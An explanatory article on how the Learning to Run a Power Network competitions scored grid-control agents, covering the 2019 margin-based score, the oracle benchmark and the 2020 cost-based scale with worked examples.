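# Scoring and scenario design in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

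## What the competitions ask of an agent and how an entry is judged

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which computer programs operate a simulated electricity transmission grid. The French grid operator Réseau de Transport d'Électricité (RTE) started the series in 2019, and universities, research institutes and other grid operators joined as partners. Each team writes a program, called the agent, that observes the grid and may change something on it every five minutes of simulated time. The organizers run the agent through unseen scenarios, each covering a day to a week of grid operation, and score the outcome.

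A blackout costs far more than a week of well-run operation, but well-run operation also costs money. Some electricity is lost as heat in the lines, and the operator has to pay power plants when it asks them to change their plans. From 2020 on, the organizers measured all these costs on a single scale, though the details changed between editions.

### How one lost line can take down a grid

A transmission operator moves electricity at high voltage from power plants to the transformers where local distribution begins. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan et al., 2020), the organizers' introduction for newcomers, lists three constraints the operator must always meet: the current in each line must stay below a limit, the voltage must stay within a range, and production must equal consumption. In L2RPN the simulator handles voltage and balance, so the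 agent only has to manage the current in the lines.

The limit on a line comes from heat. A current *I* in a line with resistance *R* produces heat at a rate of *I*²*R*, so doubling the current quadruples the heating. Hot metal expands and the line sags. If it sags far enough, electricity can jump from the line to the ground, which Kelly and colleagues give as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. It is better to disconnect an overheating line than to let this happen, and a line that stays above its thermal limit for too long therefore drops out automatically. (The same heat is also wasted energy. The operator has to buy electricity to make up for it, which is why energy losses appear as a cost in the scores.)

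Disconnecting the line protects it, but the power it carried shifts to other lines. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each at 60% of its thermal limit. If one disconnects, its power moves to the other, which is then at 120%. If that one disconnects too, the power takes a longer route through lines that may already be heavily loaded. More lines can disconnect in this way until some consumers lose power. In a real grid, power divides among many paths according to their resistance. An operator can't send electricity from a chosen plant to a chosen town, but can change the paths or how much power enters and leaves the grid at each point.

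Real operators prepare for this in advance, usually under a standard known as N-1, which requires the grid to remain within its limits after the loss of any single element. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai note in their survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the basic L2RPN rules are weaker, because an agent may run the grid in a state where one failure would cause a blackout and receives no penalty if that failure doesn't happen. One track of the NeurIPS 2020 competition added an "opponent", a program that disconnects heavily loaded lines at unannounced times.

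The organizers partly chose the thermal limits in the simulation themselves. The first competition used a small standard test grid that comes without thermal limits. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes setting the limits so that overloads would occur and simple reference agents could resolve many, but not all, of them. In the slides *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world* (2020), Antoine Marot of RTE called line capacities the main design parameter for trading off a feasible game against an interesting one.

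### One time step

Since 2020 the competitions have run on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE. Each scenario has its own chronics, which are time series of consumption, production and planned maintenance. The series have one value every five minutes, so a week has 2,016 time steps.

At each step the agent first observes the whole grid, including the flow in every line, the output of every plant, the consumption at every point and how everything is connected. The most useful quantity is usually a line's loading, which is its current divided by its thermal limit. A line with a loading above 1 is overloaded.

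The agent may then test actions before committing to one. Grid2Op's `simulate` function takes a candidate action and predicts the grid's state after it, using a forecast of production and consumption. A simple agent could test a few hundred candidates this way and pick the one with the lowest peak loading. Under the 2020 rules, the forecast reached one step ahead. By 2023 it reached an hour ahead, according to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper from Artelys, which competed that year.

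The `simulate` function uses computing time, which the organizers cap, and it doesn't predict unexpected events. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues explain in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) that in the 2026 edition, the simulated future includes the automatic disconnection of overloaded lines but not the opponent's attacks. An action that looks safe in `simulate` can therefore turn out badly a few minutes later. Even so, Marot, Donnot and colleagues report in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), their retrospective on the NeurIPS 2020 contest, that all of the top ten teams in both tracks used simulation to check their actions during the test.

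Finally the agent submits an action, or does nothing. If the action breaks a rule, Grid2Op ignores it. The simulator moves the chronics forward five minutes, computes the new flows and checks every line for overload. The rules in CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the official competition page, give a good idea of the numbers:

- A line can stay overloaded for two or three steps before it disconnects (the page's text gives two, its parameter list three). Above 200% of the thermal limit it disconnects at once.
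- The agent can change at most one substation and switch at most one line per step. It must then wait three steps before touching the same equipment again.
- The scenario ends early if some consumers lose supply, if more than one power plant loses its connection, or if the grid splits into separate pieces.

This early end, called "game over" in the rules, is the blackout that the score penalizes. It usually follows a chain of line disconnections, all of which can happen within a single step.

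### Which actions cost money

Topology actions add no cost to the score, because the operator owns the equipment and doesn't have to compensate anyone. The two kinds are line switching, which takes a line out of service or puts it back, and bus splitting, which happens inside a substation, the node where lines, plants and consumers meet. Each substation in the competitions has two busbars, conductors to which its equipment can connect, and normally all of it is on the same one. Moving some of the equipment to the second busbar splits one electrical node into two, which changes the paths the power takes.

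Bus splitting makes the problem so large. A substation with ten connected elements has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible assignments (half of them mirror images of the other half), and the NeurIPS 2020 competition had more than 70,000 discrete actions in total. RTE particularly wanted to explore these actions because human operators and conventional optimization methods make little use of them. Bus splitting costs no money, but because of the waiting times, an agent that has just used a substation can't use it again when the next problem arrives ten minutes later.

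The paid actions change how much power enters the grid at different places:

- Redispatching orders some plants to produce more than planned and others less, by the same total amount. The operator pays the producers on both sides.
- Curtailment holds a wind or solar plant below what it could produce.
- Storage actions charge or discharge batteries.

The first two competitions allowed only topology actions, according to van der Sar and colleagues. NeurIPS 2020 added redispatching, and the 2022 competition added curtailment and batteries. For the 2022 competition, Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues tied the cost of production changes to the energy market and gave battery use a fixed cost per megawatt-hour (*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, 2022). In 2023 the organizers divided the grid into three zones and let the agent act in each independently, which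 relaxed the limit of one substation per step.

Real operators can also disconnect consumers deliberately, which Kelly and colleagues rank as the most expensive remedy. L2RPN agents can't do this, and losing any consumption ends the scenario.

### Submitting an entry

Teams submit code, which the organizers run on their own server. Teams couldn't submit a file of precomputed answers instead, because every action changes the state the agent faces next. Running the code on the server also lets the organizers hide the scenarios used for judging. For training, the 2023 edition supplied 832 weekly scenarios, almost 16 years of operation, and in several editions teams could also generate more with RTE's tool.

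The NeurIPS 2020 competition followed the usual sequence, starting with a warm-up phase in which participants could report problems and the organizers could still adjust the environment. During the validation phase, teams could submit up to 20 times a day and see each version's results on a set of hidden validation scenarios. With that much feedback, a team can tune its agent to those scenarios even without seeing the data. The organizers therefore ran each team's last submission once on separate but similar test scenarios, and only this run counted for the final ranking.

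Agents also had to finish the whole set of scenarios within a time limit, which was 20 minutes in 2019 and 30 minutes in 2020. Marot and colleagues set the 2019 limit at ten times what an agent that never acts would need. The limits affected which methods could compete, because agents that searched through many simulated actions had to cut their search short to finish in time. Prize winners had to publish their code.

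### The training reward is not the score

Many entries use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. After each step in the simulator, the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behavior to make the long-run sum of rewards as large as possible. In L2RPN, each team chooses its own reward, which generally differs from the official score. The organizers ignore the reward when ranking entries and calculate the official score from what the agent did.

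There are decent reasons to train an agent on something other than the official score. That score describes a whole scenario, but learning works better with feedback soon after each action, and a bad choice may cause trouble only many steps later. Kelly and colleagues wrote that the reward should generally reflect the ultimate goal, but that a hand-crafted one may perform better in practice. The team that won both NeurIPS 2020 tracks used a very simple reward, the length of time the agent survived. It included no prices, although the organizers ranked the agent on cost.

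An entry doesn't need a reward or any learning. The runner-up in one of the 2020 tracks was a set of expert rules that simulated 200 selected topology actions. The 2026 controller by Krame Kadurha and colleagues has no learned component either. It ranks candidate actions by a formula that combines line loading, curtailment and redispatching, and that differs from the official score. A high score is therefore evidence of how an agent behaved in the test scenarios, but much weaker evidence of what its designers optimized.

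### The editions

Most editions are named after the conference that hosted them. The grids are versions of two standard test networks, with 14 and 118 substations, or a 36-substation part of the larger one. The main 2023 competition was a joint project of RTE and the Île-de-France region around Paris. A smaller contest at Delft that year was open only to students and researchers in the Netherlands, according to DAI Energy Lab's *Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competition* (2023). Van der Sar and colleagues describe it as a repeat of the 2022 competition. The 2026 edition belongs to AI4REALNET, a project that planned three competitions for that year, on power grids, railways and air traffic, as announced in AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions*. Its power grid environment is based on the one used in the Île-de-France competition.

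| Edition | Grid | What the organizers scored |
|---|---|---|
| IJCNN 2019 | 14 substations, 20 lines | Spare capacity on the lines; nothing for a scenario with a blackout |
| WCCI 2020 | 36 substations, 59 lines | Cost of operation and blackouts |
| NeurIPS 2020 | 36 substations (robustness track); 118 substations (adaptability track) | Cost of energy losses, redispatching and blackouts |
| ICAPS 2021 | 36 substations | Grid operation, plus alarms sent to a human operator before a failure |
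| WCCI 2022 | 186 lines, 62 generators | Cost of energy losses, production changes, battery use and blackouts |
| Île-de-France 2023 | 118 substations, 186 lines | Operating cost including blackouts, use of renewable energy, and alerts about line failures the agent might not survive |
| AI4REALNET 2026 | 118 substations, 186 lines | Operating cost including blackouts, and use of renewable energy |

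## The 2019 competition: scoring spare capacity on the lines

The score in the first L2RPN competition measured how much spare capacity was left on the lines and did not include prices. A blackout set the score to zero for the whole scenario. The competition opened in May 2019 and ran for about six weeks. According to Marot and colleagues, 100 people signed up and 15 were particularly active.

The grid's 14 substations and 20 lines connected 5 power plants and 11 points of consumption. It ran on pypownet, a simulator that RTE used before Grid2Op. *L2RPN Challenge*, the winning team's slides (Shi, Lan and colleagues, 2019), explains that agents had only topology actions and were already limited to one substation change and one line switch per step. A line above 150% of its thermal limit disconnected at once (the NeurIPS 2020 rules allowed 200%). Below that, the agent had two steps to fix an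 overload. A line that disconnected stayed out for at least ten steps, or 50 minutes.

### From margins to a score

At each step, the organizers computed a margin for every line, which is the unused share of its thermal limit:

margin = max(0, 1 − current / thermal limit)

A line at 60% of its limit has a margin of 0.4, and an overloaded line has a margin of 0, however large the overload. The organizers then applied the function f(x) = 1 − (1 − x)² to each margin and added up the results for all 20 lines.

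This is simpler than it looks. For a line within its limit, 1 minus the margin is just the loading *r*, so the line earns 1 − *r*². The whole grid earns between 0 and 20 points per step. The square makes relief on heavily loaded lines worth more:

| Change in loading | Points before | Points after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 75% | 0.0975 | 0.4375 | 0.34 |
| 30% to 10% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

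Both changes free up a fifth of the line's capacity, but the first adds about four times as much to the score. Marot and colleagues wanted this difference because heavily loaded lines are the first to become bottlenecks, while extra room on a nearly empty line doesn't let the grid carry more.

They also expected a better score to come with lower energy losses. The score subtracts an amount that grows with the square of the current, as the heat in a line does. But it weights each line by its limit and ignores its resistance, so it is a rough proxy for losses and can improve even when losses rise.

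An illegal action, such as reusing a substation during its waiting time, scored zero for that step. A blackout scored zero for the entire scenario, even if it happened in the last five minutes of a three-day scenario. The total score was the sum over all scenarios, so a three-day scenario could contribute about three times as much as a one-day scenario.

Some published descriptions of this formula are wrong. The starting kit from ChaLearn, which hosted the competition with RTE, divides the spare capacity by the current instead of the limit, which would give an almost empty line an enormous number of points. But the kit's sample run earned 1,542 points in 100 steps, or 15.4 per step, which fits the 20-point scale. The documentation of Grid2Op, which includes a later version of the 2019 score, describes it as a sum of squared margins. That would favor relieving lightly loaded lines over heavily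 loaded ones, because going from 30% to 10% would gain 0.32 and going from 95% to 75% only 0.06. The code below that description computes 1 − *r*², as in the organizers' paper.

The score also left out several things the simulator's developers had considered. *Default environments*, pypownet's documentation of its ready-made test grids, describes a reward that subtracts points for each switch the agent operates and for each element that isn't in its usual position. The reasons given are that a crew may have to travel to the switch and that human operators know the usual layout best. Under the 2019 score, an agent could rearrange the grid as often as the rules allowed and lost points only if the margins got worse.

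### What a disconnected line was worth

A disconnected line carries no current, so under the formula it has a margin of 1 and receives the full point, as a working line with no load would.

The code matches the formula. In Lerousseau's *Source code for pypownet.grid*, the function that computes currents starts every line at zero and fills in a value only for lines in service. The later version in Grid2Op adds up all lines without checking whether they are connected. The winners' paper, *AI-Based Autonomous Line Flow Control via Topology Adjustment for Maximizing Time-Series ATCs* (Lan, Duan and colleagues, 2019), gives the same sum, with no exception for disconnected lines. None of these is the script that ran on the competition server, but disconnected lines very likely received the full score of 1. A line disconnected because of an overload would therefore have scored 0 while overloaded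 and 1 afterward.

An agent usually can't gain points by disconnecting lines on purpose, because the current moves to other lines, which then score lower. For example, two identical parallel lines at 30% of capacity earn 1.82 points together. If the agent disconnects one, the other goes to 60% and the pair earns 1.64.

Disconnecting a line can raise the score when lines have very different limits, and the limits on this grid ranged from 100 to 997 amperes. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 amperes carries 60, in parallel with a line with a limit of 1,000 that carries 300. Together they earn 1.55 points. If the agent disconnects the small line, the large one carries all 360 amperes and the pair earns 1.87. The agent would gain points even though the grid had lost a spare path and, if the current had divided according to resistance, heat losses had risen by 20%.

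There is little sign that teams exploited this. Marot and colleagues write that most participants avoided line switching because it often does harm when the grid is already overloaded. The runner-up trained its agent only on substation actions. The winning agent had line switching among its 251 possible actions and chose between candidates by simulated score, which would have included the free point. But the submitted version acted only when it predicted that a line would exceed 88.5% of its limit, so it wasn't switching lines off during quiet hours to collect points. Any benefit it got was probably a side effect.

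### Making overloads frequent but solvable

The organizers set the thermal limits themselves, so they could decide where overloads would occur. On such a small grid, frequent overloads can easily become unsolvable.

A western and an eastern corridor connect the southern transmission part of the grid to the northern distribution part. If both were overloaded at once, no topology action could help, because the power would have no third path. The organizers therefore set tight limits mainly in the western corridor. They gave the other lines limits above the highest flow that occurred in the reference topology, the normal layout with every line in service and no substation split.

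When the agent never acted, the western lines were overloaded about 3% of the time. Across 50 month-long scenarios, Marot and colleagues counted 3,230 overloads on Wednesdays between 18:00 and 21:00, none on any day between 2:00 and 5:00, and very few at weekends. Most overloads occurred during the evening peak in consumption, and others around noon, when solar production was high.

An unhandled overload can end a scenario quickly. *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues, 2021), the runner-up team's paper, describes a collapse on this grid that takes about a quarter of an hour. One line disconnects, and a second follows two steps later. One step after that, two more lines reach 312% and 174% of their limits and disconnect together, which cuts off part of the grid.

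To check that overloads were solvable, the organizers ran simple agents that each kept the grid in one fixed layout chosen by experts. Together these agents solved 85% of the overloads, so a suitable layout usually existed, but an agent still had to find it and reach it in time. A greedy agent, which simulated each action individually and took the one with the best immediate result, did poorly in some scenarios because it got stuck in bad layouts.

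The organizers left out planned maintenance and random line failures because, on such a small grid, these would mostly have created unsolvable situations. All the data came from January, according to ChaLearn's kit. An agent could therefore do well without being tested on summer conditions or on a grid with a line out for repair.

### Choosing the ten secret scenarios

The organizers used the same four criteria for the validation scenarios and for the ten test scenarios:

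- **Difficulty.** In July 2020 Marot gave the mix for the test set. The do-nothing agent could finish two easy scenarios. It failed in six medium ones, which the organizers' other reference agents could solve. None of the reference agents could solve the two hard ones.
- **Task.** Some scenarios had overloads in the morning and others at the evening peak. One had no overloads at all, and in others the overloads went away by themselves.
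- **Day of the week.** Consumption on a Sunday looks quite different from consumption on a Wednesday.
- **Length.** The scenarios lasted one to three days. Short ones suit greedy agents, and long ones suit agents that keep the grid stable.

The scenarios without serious problems tested whether an agent acted at random or overreacted, but only indirectly, because actions themselves carried no penalty. An agent that made needless changes to the grid lost points only if they reduced the margins, and failed the scenario only if they caused a blackout.

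During the competition, teams saw their score on each validation scenario and the time step of any blackout. For the test scenarios they saw only the total. An agent that didn't finish within the 20-minute limit got no score. The limit was easy to meet for agents that did most of their computation during training. The winning agent took about 50 milliseconds per decision, so ten three-day scenarios would have needed about seven minutes of decision time.

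### Who finished, and what happened on longer scenarios

Only three entries finished all ten test scenarios, which showed that even the two hard ones could be solved. All three used machine learning. Two of them, "Lebron James" and "Stephan Curry", came from the research institute GEIRI North America, which won the competition. The third, "LearningRL", came from Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues, who finished second.

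Three other leading entries each failed one test scenario. Two of them, the machine-learning agent "Kamikaze" and the expert system "Smart Dispatcher", had finished every validation scenario, which the organizers had chosen by the same criteria as the test scenarios.

The two best teams, GEIRI and LearningRL, took quite different approaches. GEIRI first trained a neural network to predict the scores of different actions, then improved it with reinforcement learning. When a line was about to exceed the threshold, the agent simulated the network's highest-rated actions before choosing one. LearningRL's agent was the only leading entry to rely entirely on what it had learned, without calling the simulator during the test. It ended up acting on only two substations.

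After the competition, Marot and colleagues ran agents on a larger batch of month-long scenarios. GEIRI's agent failed 5 of them, LearningRL's 11 and Smart Dispatcher 9. No agent survived scenario 37. The organizers had released these scenarios for training, which makes the failures more worrying. Smart Dispatcher now did slightly better than the runner-up, LearningRL, even though it had failed a test scenario in the competition and LearningRL had passed them all. The competition's ten short test scenarios were probably too few to separate these two agents.

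The teams' own tests also suggest that length was a problem. Lan and colleagues' agent had between 0 and 2 blackouts on 200 unseen one-day scenarios, depending on the threshold for acting, but performed badly in 12 of 200 scenarios that lasted 18 days each. Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues later tested their approach on 150 week-long scenarios, and the agent finished 120. If failures are spread evenly over time, an agent with this record gets through 20 days of operation only about half the time, and the ten test scenarios totaled between 10 and 30 days. This estimate is crude because the organizers picked the test scenarios partly for their difficulty, but luck may well have affected who finished.

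The one-day tests by Lan and colleagues also show how far survival outweighed everything else in the score:

| Agent | Blackouts in 200 scenarios | Mean score, all scenarios | Mean score, finished scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent | 91 | 2,471 | 4,535 |
| Trained, acts above 85% loading | 0 | 4,253 | 4,253 |
| Trained, acts above 92.5% loading | 0 | 4,493 | 4,493 |
| Trained, acts above 97.5% loading | 2 | 4,446 | 4,491 |

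The trained agents' advantage over the do-nothing agent comes entirely from avoiding blackouts. The do-nothing agent had the highest average score in the scenarios it finished, although these were presumably the easier days. Acting earlier also lowered the score. An agent that stepped in at 85% scored about 240 points a day less than one that waited for 92.5%, even though it picked the action with the best simulated score each time. This is probably because an action that looks good for the next five minutes can leave the grid in a poor layout for hours.

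A team lost about 4,500 points for a blackout in a one-day scenario, as much as the difference between these two thresholds over 19 days, so any team that calculated this would have worked on avoiding blackouts first.

### No learning signal during an overload

A line at 150% of its limit and a line at 105% both earn 0 points. Reducing a line's loading from 150% to 105% may be exactly what the grid needs, but it doesn't change the line's part of the score. An agent trained on this score gets no signal until the loading falls below 100% or the scenario ends. Marot and colleagues call their own score a poor training reward for this reason.

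Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues had a related problem with the simulator's simplest reward, which was +1 for each step survived and −1 for a blackout. After 5,000 training runs, their agent still couldn't keep the grid going for more than 50 steps. Such a reward gives no information about how close the lines are to their limits. They replaced it with a sum over all lines:

- A line with loading *r* up to 0.95 earns 0.95 − *r*.
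- Above 0.95, it earns *α*(0.95 − *r*), which is negative.
- A blackout costs 100 points.

With *α* = 10, the agent loses 5.5 points for a line at 150% and 1 point for a line at 105%, so it gains 4.5 points by reducing the overload from 150% to 105%. Below 95% the reward is linear, and freeing up 20% of capacity earns the same on a heavily loaded line as on a lightly loaded one. In that range, the reward therefore lacks the preference for relieving heavily loaded lines that the organizers had built into f.

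The team also made the training environment easier at first. For the first 6,000 runs, overloaded lines never disconnected, so the agent could see the consequences of its mistakes without ending the scenario. In the next stage, a line disconnected after 15 steps above 200%. The real rules applied only from run 14,000 on. The weight *α* rose from 1 to 5 to 10 over the three stages. Training in stages seems to have mattered a lot, since an agent that trained under the real rules from the start, with the same reward, finished only a few of the 150 week-long scenarios.

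But the official score was still of some use for training. GEIRI's agent learned from a nearly identical reward, the average of 1 − *r*² over all lines, with −1 for a blackout. To work around the flat region, GEIRI started the agent from examples of good and bad actions, had it try its best candidates in the simulator during training, and had it act before lines were overloaded, while better actions still scored higher than worse ones.

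### The oracle

Agents were supposed to finish each scenario while keeping the margins as large as possible at all times. We can't judge from a raw score of, say, 4,400 points whether 4,500 or 5,500 would have been possible, so Marot and colleagues built an oracle, a program that knows the entire scenario in advance and looks for the best sequence of topology actions.

The method works because topology actions have no influence on consumption or production. For a given moment in the scenario, the flows depend only on the current layout of the grid, however the agent arrived at it. The organizers could therefore compute the score of each layout separately and work out the best route between layouts afterwards:

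1. They selected a small set of useful actions, namely alternative configurations for five substations and the switching of four lines.
2. They combined these actions into thousands of possible layouts.
3. They ran every layout through the whole scenario without changing it and recorded its score at each step.
4. They connected two layouts from one step to the next whenever the rules allowed an agent to move between them. Each connection was worth the score of the layout it led to.
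5. They searched for the path from start to end with the highest total.

In a toy example, layout A earns 16 points at each of three steps. Layout C would earn 19 at the third step, but an agent can reach it only through layout B, which earns 15 at the second. Staying in A gives 48 points, while going from A through B to C gives 50. A greedy agent stays in A because 16 is more than 15. The oracle takes the path through B, despite the lower score at the second step, because it compares totals over all three steps.

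The organizers then put the agents on a scale where the do-nothing agent gets 0 and the oracle 100:

normalized score = 100 × (agent − do-nothing) / (oracle − do-nothing)

In this comparison, the do-nothing agent could continue through situations that would normally cause a blackout, so the scale measured only how well an agent used the lines. The oracle beat every agent while following the same operational rules, but it is not a perfect upper bound because it considered only the selected actions, and a better sequence may use others.

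GEIRI's agent scored between 47 and 93 on the ten test scenarios, with an average of 72. Smart Dispatcher averaged 43 and had one score of −10.5, worse than doing nothing. It acted far more often than the learning agents and went back and forth erratically when the grid was heavily loaded, so it may have caused some of the overloads it was trying to fix.

Marot and colleagues conclude that agents didn't optimize the flows well. This seems a bit harsh on the winner, which got almost three quarters of the available improvement without knowing the future. No real agent could score 100. But the oracle's method supports their view, because it changed the grid every two or three steps on average, while the learning agents mostly waited for problems to arise.

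It's less clear that an agent should behave like the oracle. An agent that maximizes the 2019 score would change the topology every 10 to 15 minutes, day and night, because the score doesn't penalize switching. An agent that leaves a safe grid alone scores lower, but many operators might prefer it.

The organizers reopened the test case as a public benchmark in August 2019 and invited people to close the gap to the oracle. The leaderboard on CodaLab's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2019) lists only three entries, two with identical scores. Marot and colleagues also took the result as a criticism of their design and wrote that they needed scores with stronger incentives. The 2020 competitions replaced the margins with a cost that included the price of energy losses, though agents still did little to reduce them.

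## The 2020 score: one cost for losses, redispatching and blackouts

In 2020, the organizers scored each scenario by adding up what the grid operator would have paid for energy losses and redispatching, plus a penalty for the remaining time if there was a blackout. They then converted this total cost to a score between -100 and 100. In 2019, an agent had lost all its earlier points if there was a blackout. Under the 2020 rules, an agent that failed on the sixth day of a week scored much better than one that failed on the first.

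### What goes on the bill

The official rules of the NeurIPS 2020 robustness track on CodaLab set out three costs. The first is for the electricity that the operator buys to make up for energy losses:

cost of losses = energy lost × marginal price

The marginal price is per megawatt-hour. The rules don't give its source, but RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.l2RPNSandBoxScore* takes it from the most expensive generator running at that moment. This formula counts the actual waste as a cost, which the 2019 margins could only approximate.

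The second cost is for redispatching:

cost of redispatching = 2 × redispatched energy × marginal price

The factor of 2 is there because the operator pays both producers. If an agent shifts 100 MW of production from one plant to another, the operator pays the marginal price for both the decrease and the increase. It pays again at every step while the plants are off their planned production.

This simplifies the real cost of redispatching. Kelly and colleagues explain that a market normally decides which plants run, based on their prices, so an operator that intervenes may have to replace cheap electricity with expensive electricity. Under the written formula, an agent pays the same whichever two plants it picks, so it has little reason to look for a cheap pair.

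The third cost applies after a blackout, at every step until the scenario would have ended:

cost of a blackout = consumption not supplied × marginal price × β

The rules specify only that β is greater than 1. The total cost of a scenario is the cost of losses and redispatching up to the blackout, plus the blackout cost from then on. If the agent reaches the end, there is no blackout cost.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a grid has a constant consumption of 1,000 MW and loses 20 MW in its lines. The price is $60 per megawatt-hour, or $5 per megawatt for each five-minute step, and β is 2.

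| Item | Cost per step | Cost over a full week |
|---|---|---|
| Energy losses of 20 MW | $100 | $201,600 |
| Redispatching 100 MW | $1,000 | $2,016,000 |
| Blackout | $10,000 | $20,160,000 |

With these numbers, one step of blackout costs as much as 100 steps of energy losses. The exact ratio depends on the assumptions, but according to the rules, consumption is far larger than either the losses or the redispatched energy.

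### Why topology actions are free

Topology actions add nothing to the cost, since the operator owns the grid. The rules call them "mostly free". In his July 2020 slides, Marot marked topology changes with $0, redispatching with three dollar signs and disconnecting consumers with five.

The zero price also suited the organizers' aim of getting teams to explore these actions. In the example above, suppose an agent can solve a problem by either splitting a substation or redispatching 100 MW. The split is cheaper unless it raises losses by more than 200 MW, which would be more than ten times their normal level.

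Frequent switching wears out equipment. Marot and colleagues mention this expensive degradation in their retrospective as a reason to limit how often an agent can act on the same equipment. So the organizers handled wear through the waiting times and the limit on actions per step. As in 2019, the score didn't penalize switching within these limits.

### What the rules leave out about blackouts

The formula makes two simplifications, both acknowledged in the rules. In a real blackout, the operator eventually restarts the grid, but the formula adds a blackout cost for every remaining step of the scenario. The formula also has no separate term for the damage a blackout does to the wider economy. The first simplification raises the penalty and the second lowers it, though β could cover some of the economic damage. The rules include no estimate of either effect.

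The organizers accepted the first simplification because they wanted agents to keep the grid running as long as possible. But it makes the penalty depend mostly on when the blackout happens. In the example, a blackout at the start of the week costs $20 million and one at the last step costs $10,000, though the grid and the number of people without power are the same. The formula is a reasonable way to rank agents by how long they last, but I wouldn't read the dollar amounts as estimates of damage.

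The formula also treats every blackout as total. A scenario ends as soon as any consumer loses supply, and from then on RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_2020_scores* charges for the whole grid's consumption, however many consumers were cut off.

### From dollars to points

According to CodaLab, a do-nothing agent's cost could reach billions of dollars. The organizers found it hard to compare two agents at a glance with numbers that large, so they converted each scenario's cost to points using four reference agents. The last column continues the example and assumes that the do-nothing agent causes a blackout after 200 steps, or almost 17 hours.

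| Score | Reference agent | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| -100 | Has a blackout immediately | $20,160,000 |
| 0 | Never acts | $18,180,000 |
| 80 | Finishes the scenario on a grid where overloaded lines never disconnect, and only reconnects lines after maintenance | $201,600 |
| 100 | Does the same with 20% lower losses | $161,280 |

Between these points, RTE's code interpolates in a straight line. For an agent that does better than the do-nothing agent but costs more than the reference agent at 80, this gives:

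score = 80 × (do-nothing cost − agent's cost) / (do-nothing cost − reference cost at 80)

The agents at 80 and 100 are theoretical, because no real entry could let lines run above their limits indefinitely. According to the rules, 100 may be out of reach and a positive score is already pretty good. A score of exactly -100 usually meant something was wrong with the submission. Marot and colleagues report that the organizers also gave -100 to agents that ran out of computing time.

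The leaderboard showed the average score over all 24 scenarios, so every week counted equally. If the organizers had added up the dollar costs instead, weeks with high consumption would have counted for more, because a blackout costs more in those weeks.

In the example, one point corresponds to about $225,000 below a score of 80 and about $2,000 above it. The organizers chose this difference because they wanted to reward lower operating costs as well as survival. If they had used the same slope above 80 as below it, cutting losses by 20% would have earned only 0.18 points instead of 20.

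An agent that finishes the week with losses 3% above the reference drops about 0.03 points, but one with losses 3% below it gains 3 points. Redispatching 100 MW for a whole day costs $288,000, which lowers the score by 1.3 points, while a blackout one day before the end lowers it by 12.7 points. Redispatching is therefore the better choice for an agent at risk of a blackout, unless the blackout would come very close to the end.

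The same redispatching makes a score above 80 impossible, because its $288,000 cost is more than the losses for the entire week. Even one hour of redispatching 100 MW costs as much as 6% of the week's losses, and the agent would have to cut losses by that much just to get back to 80. This may be one reason why no team won the points for cutting losses.

Later papers often describe the scale more simply. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), which tested agents on scenarios from the 2022 competition, gives 80 as the score for completing every episode. That is a good approximation when the do-nothing agent fails in every scenario, but it can be far off when that agent survives.

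### When doing nothing is enough

The do-nothing agent always scores 0, even if it completes the whole week. When it does, its cost is about the same as the cost of the reference agent at 80. The two can't have different scores, so the rules don't use the 80 mark in these scenarios. An agent that finishes one with the same losses as the do-nothing agent also scores 0.

This confused at least one experienced participant. In *0 Score Issue*, posted in May 2020 on the forum of a smaller practice competition, djmax008 (2020) asked why an agent that finished a scenario without a blackout had scored -0.0. (Marot and colleagues associate this username with the team that won in 2019.) Benjamin Donnot of RTE replied, "This is not a bug." He explained that the do-nothing agent had also finished the scenario and that the submitted agent hadn't reduced the operating cost.

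The choice makes sense if 0 is supposed to mean "no better than doing nothing". Otherwise, an agent that never acts would collect 80 points for every quiet week. These scenarios also show whether an agent causes trouble on a grid that doesn't need help. In RTE's code, the scale for them has only three points:

- An immediate blackout scores -100. With constant consumption, an agent that fails halfway through the week gets about -50.
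- Matching the do-nothing agent's cost scores 0. An agent that finishes but has slightly higher losses, or pays for a little unnecessary redispatching, gets a slightly negative score.
- Cutting the losses by 20% scores 100.

Each percent of losses saved is therefore worth 5 points in these scenarios and 1 point in the others. An agent that ignores losses can gain almost no points in a quiet week but can lose up to 100.

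The scale also has a sudden jump. An agent that finishes the week scores 80 points if the do-nothing agent fails one five-minute step before the end, but the same performance scores 0 if the do-nothing agent also finishes.

The number of quiet weeks in a test set therefore affects the average score. If the do-nothing agent survives 2 of 24 scenarios, an agent that finishes all 24 at the reference cost averages 73.3 rather than 80. A team can't compare averages from two sets of scenarios without knowing how many quiet weeks each contains.

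### What one more step is worth

If consumption, price and losses are constant, each extra step an agent survives saves the same amount, because it replaces one step of blackout cost with one step of operating cost. The score then depends only on when the agent and the do-nothing agent fail. The price and β cancel out, so teams could estimate how many points an extra step was worth without knowing β.

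If the do-nothing agent fails after 200 steps of a 2,016-step week, the score rises from -100 to 0 over the first 200 steps, so each step short of 200 lowers the score by 100/200 = 0.5 points. The score then rises from 0 to 80 over the remaining 1,816 steps, so each step beyond 200 adds 80/1,816, or about 0.044 points.

| Agent fails after | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 steps | -50 |
| 190 steps | -5 |
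| 200 steps | 0 |
| 210 steps | 0.4 |
| 1,108 steps | 40 |
| Finishes all 2,016 steps | 80 |

An agent that fails 10 steps before the do-nothing agent loses 5 points. To earn 5 points, it would have to last about 114 steps (nine and a half hours) longer than the do-nothing agent.

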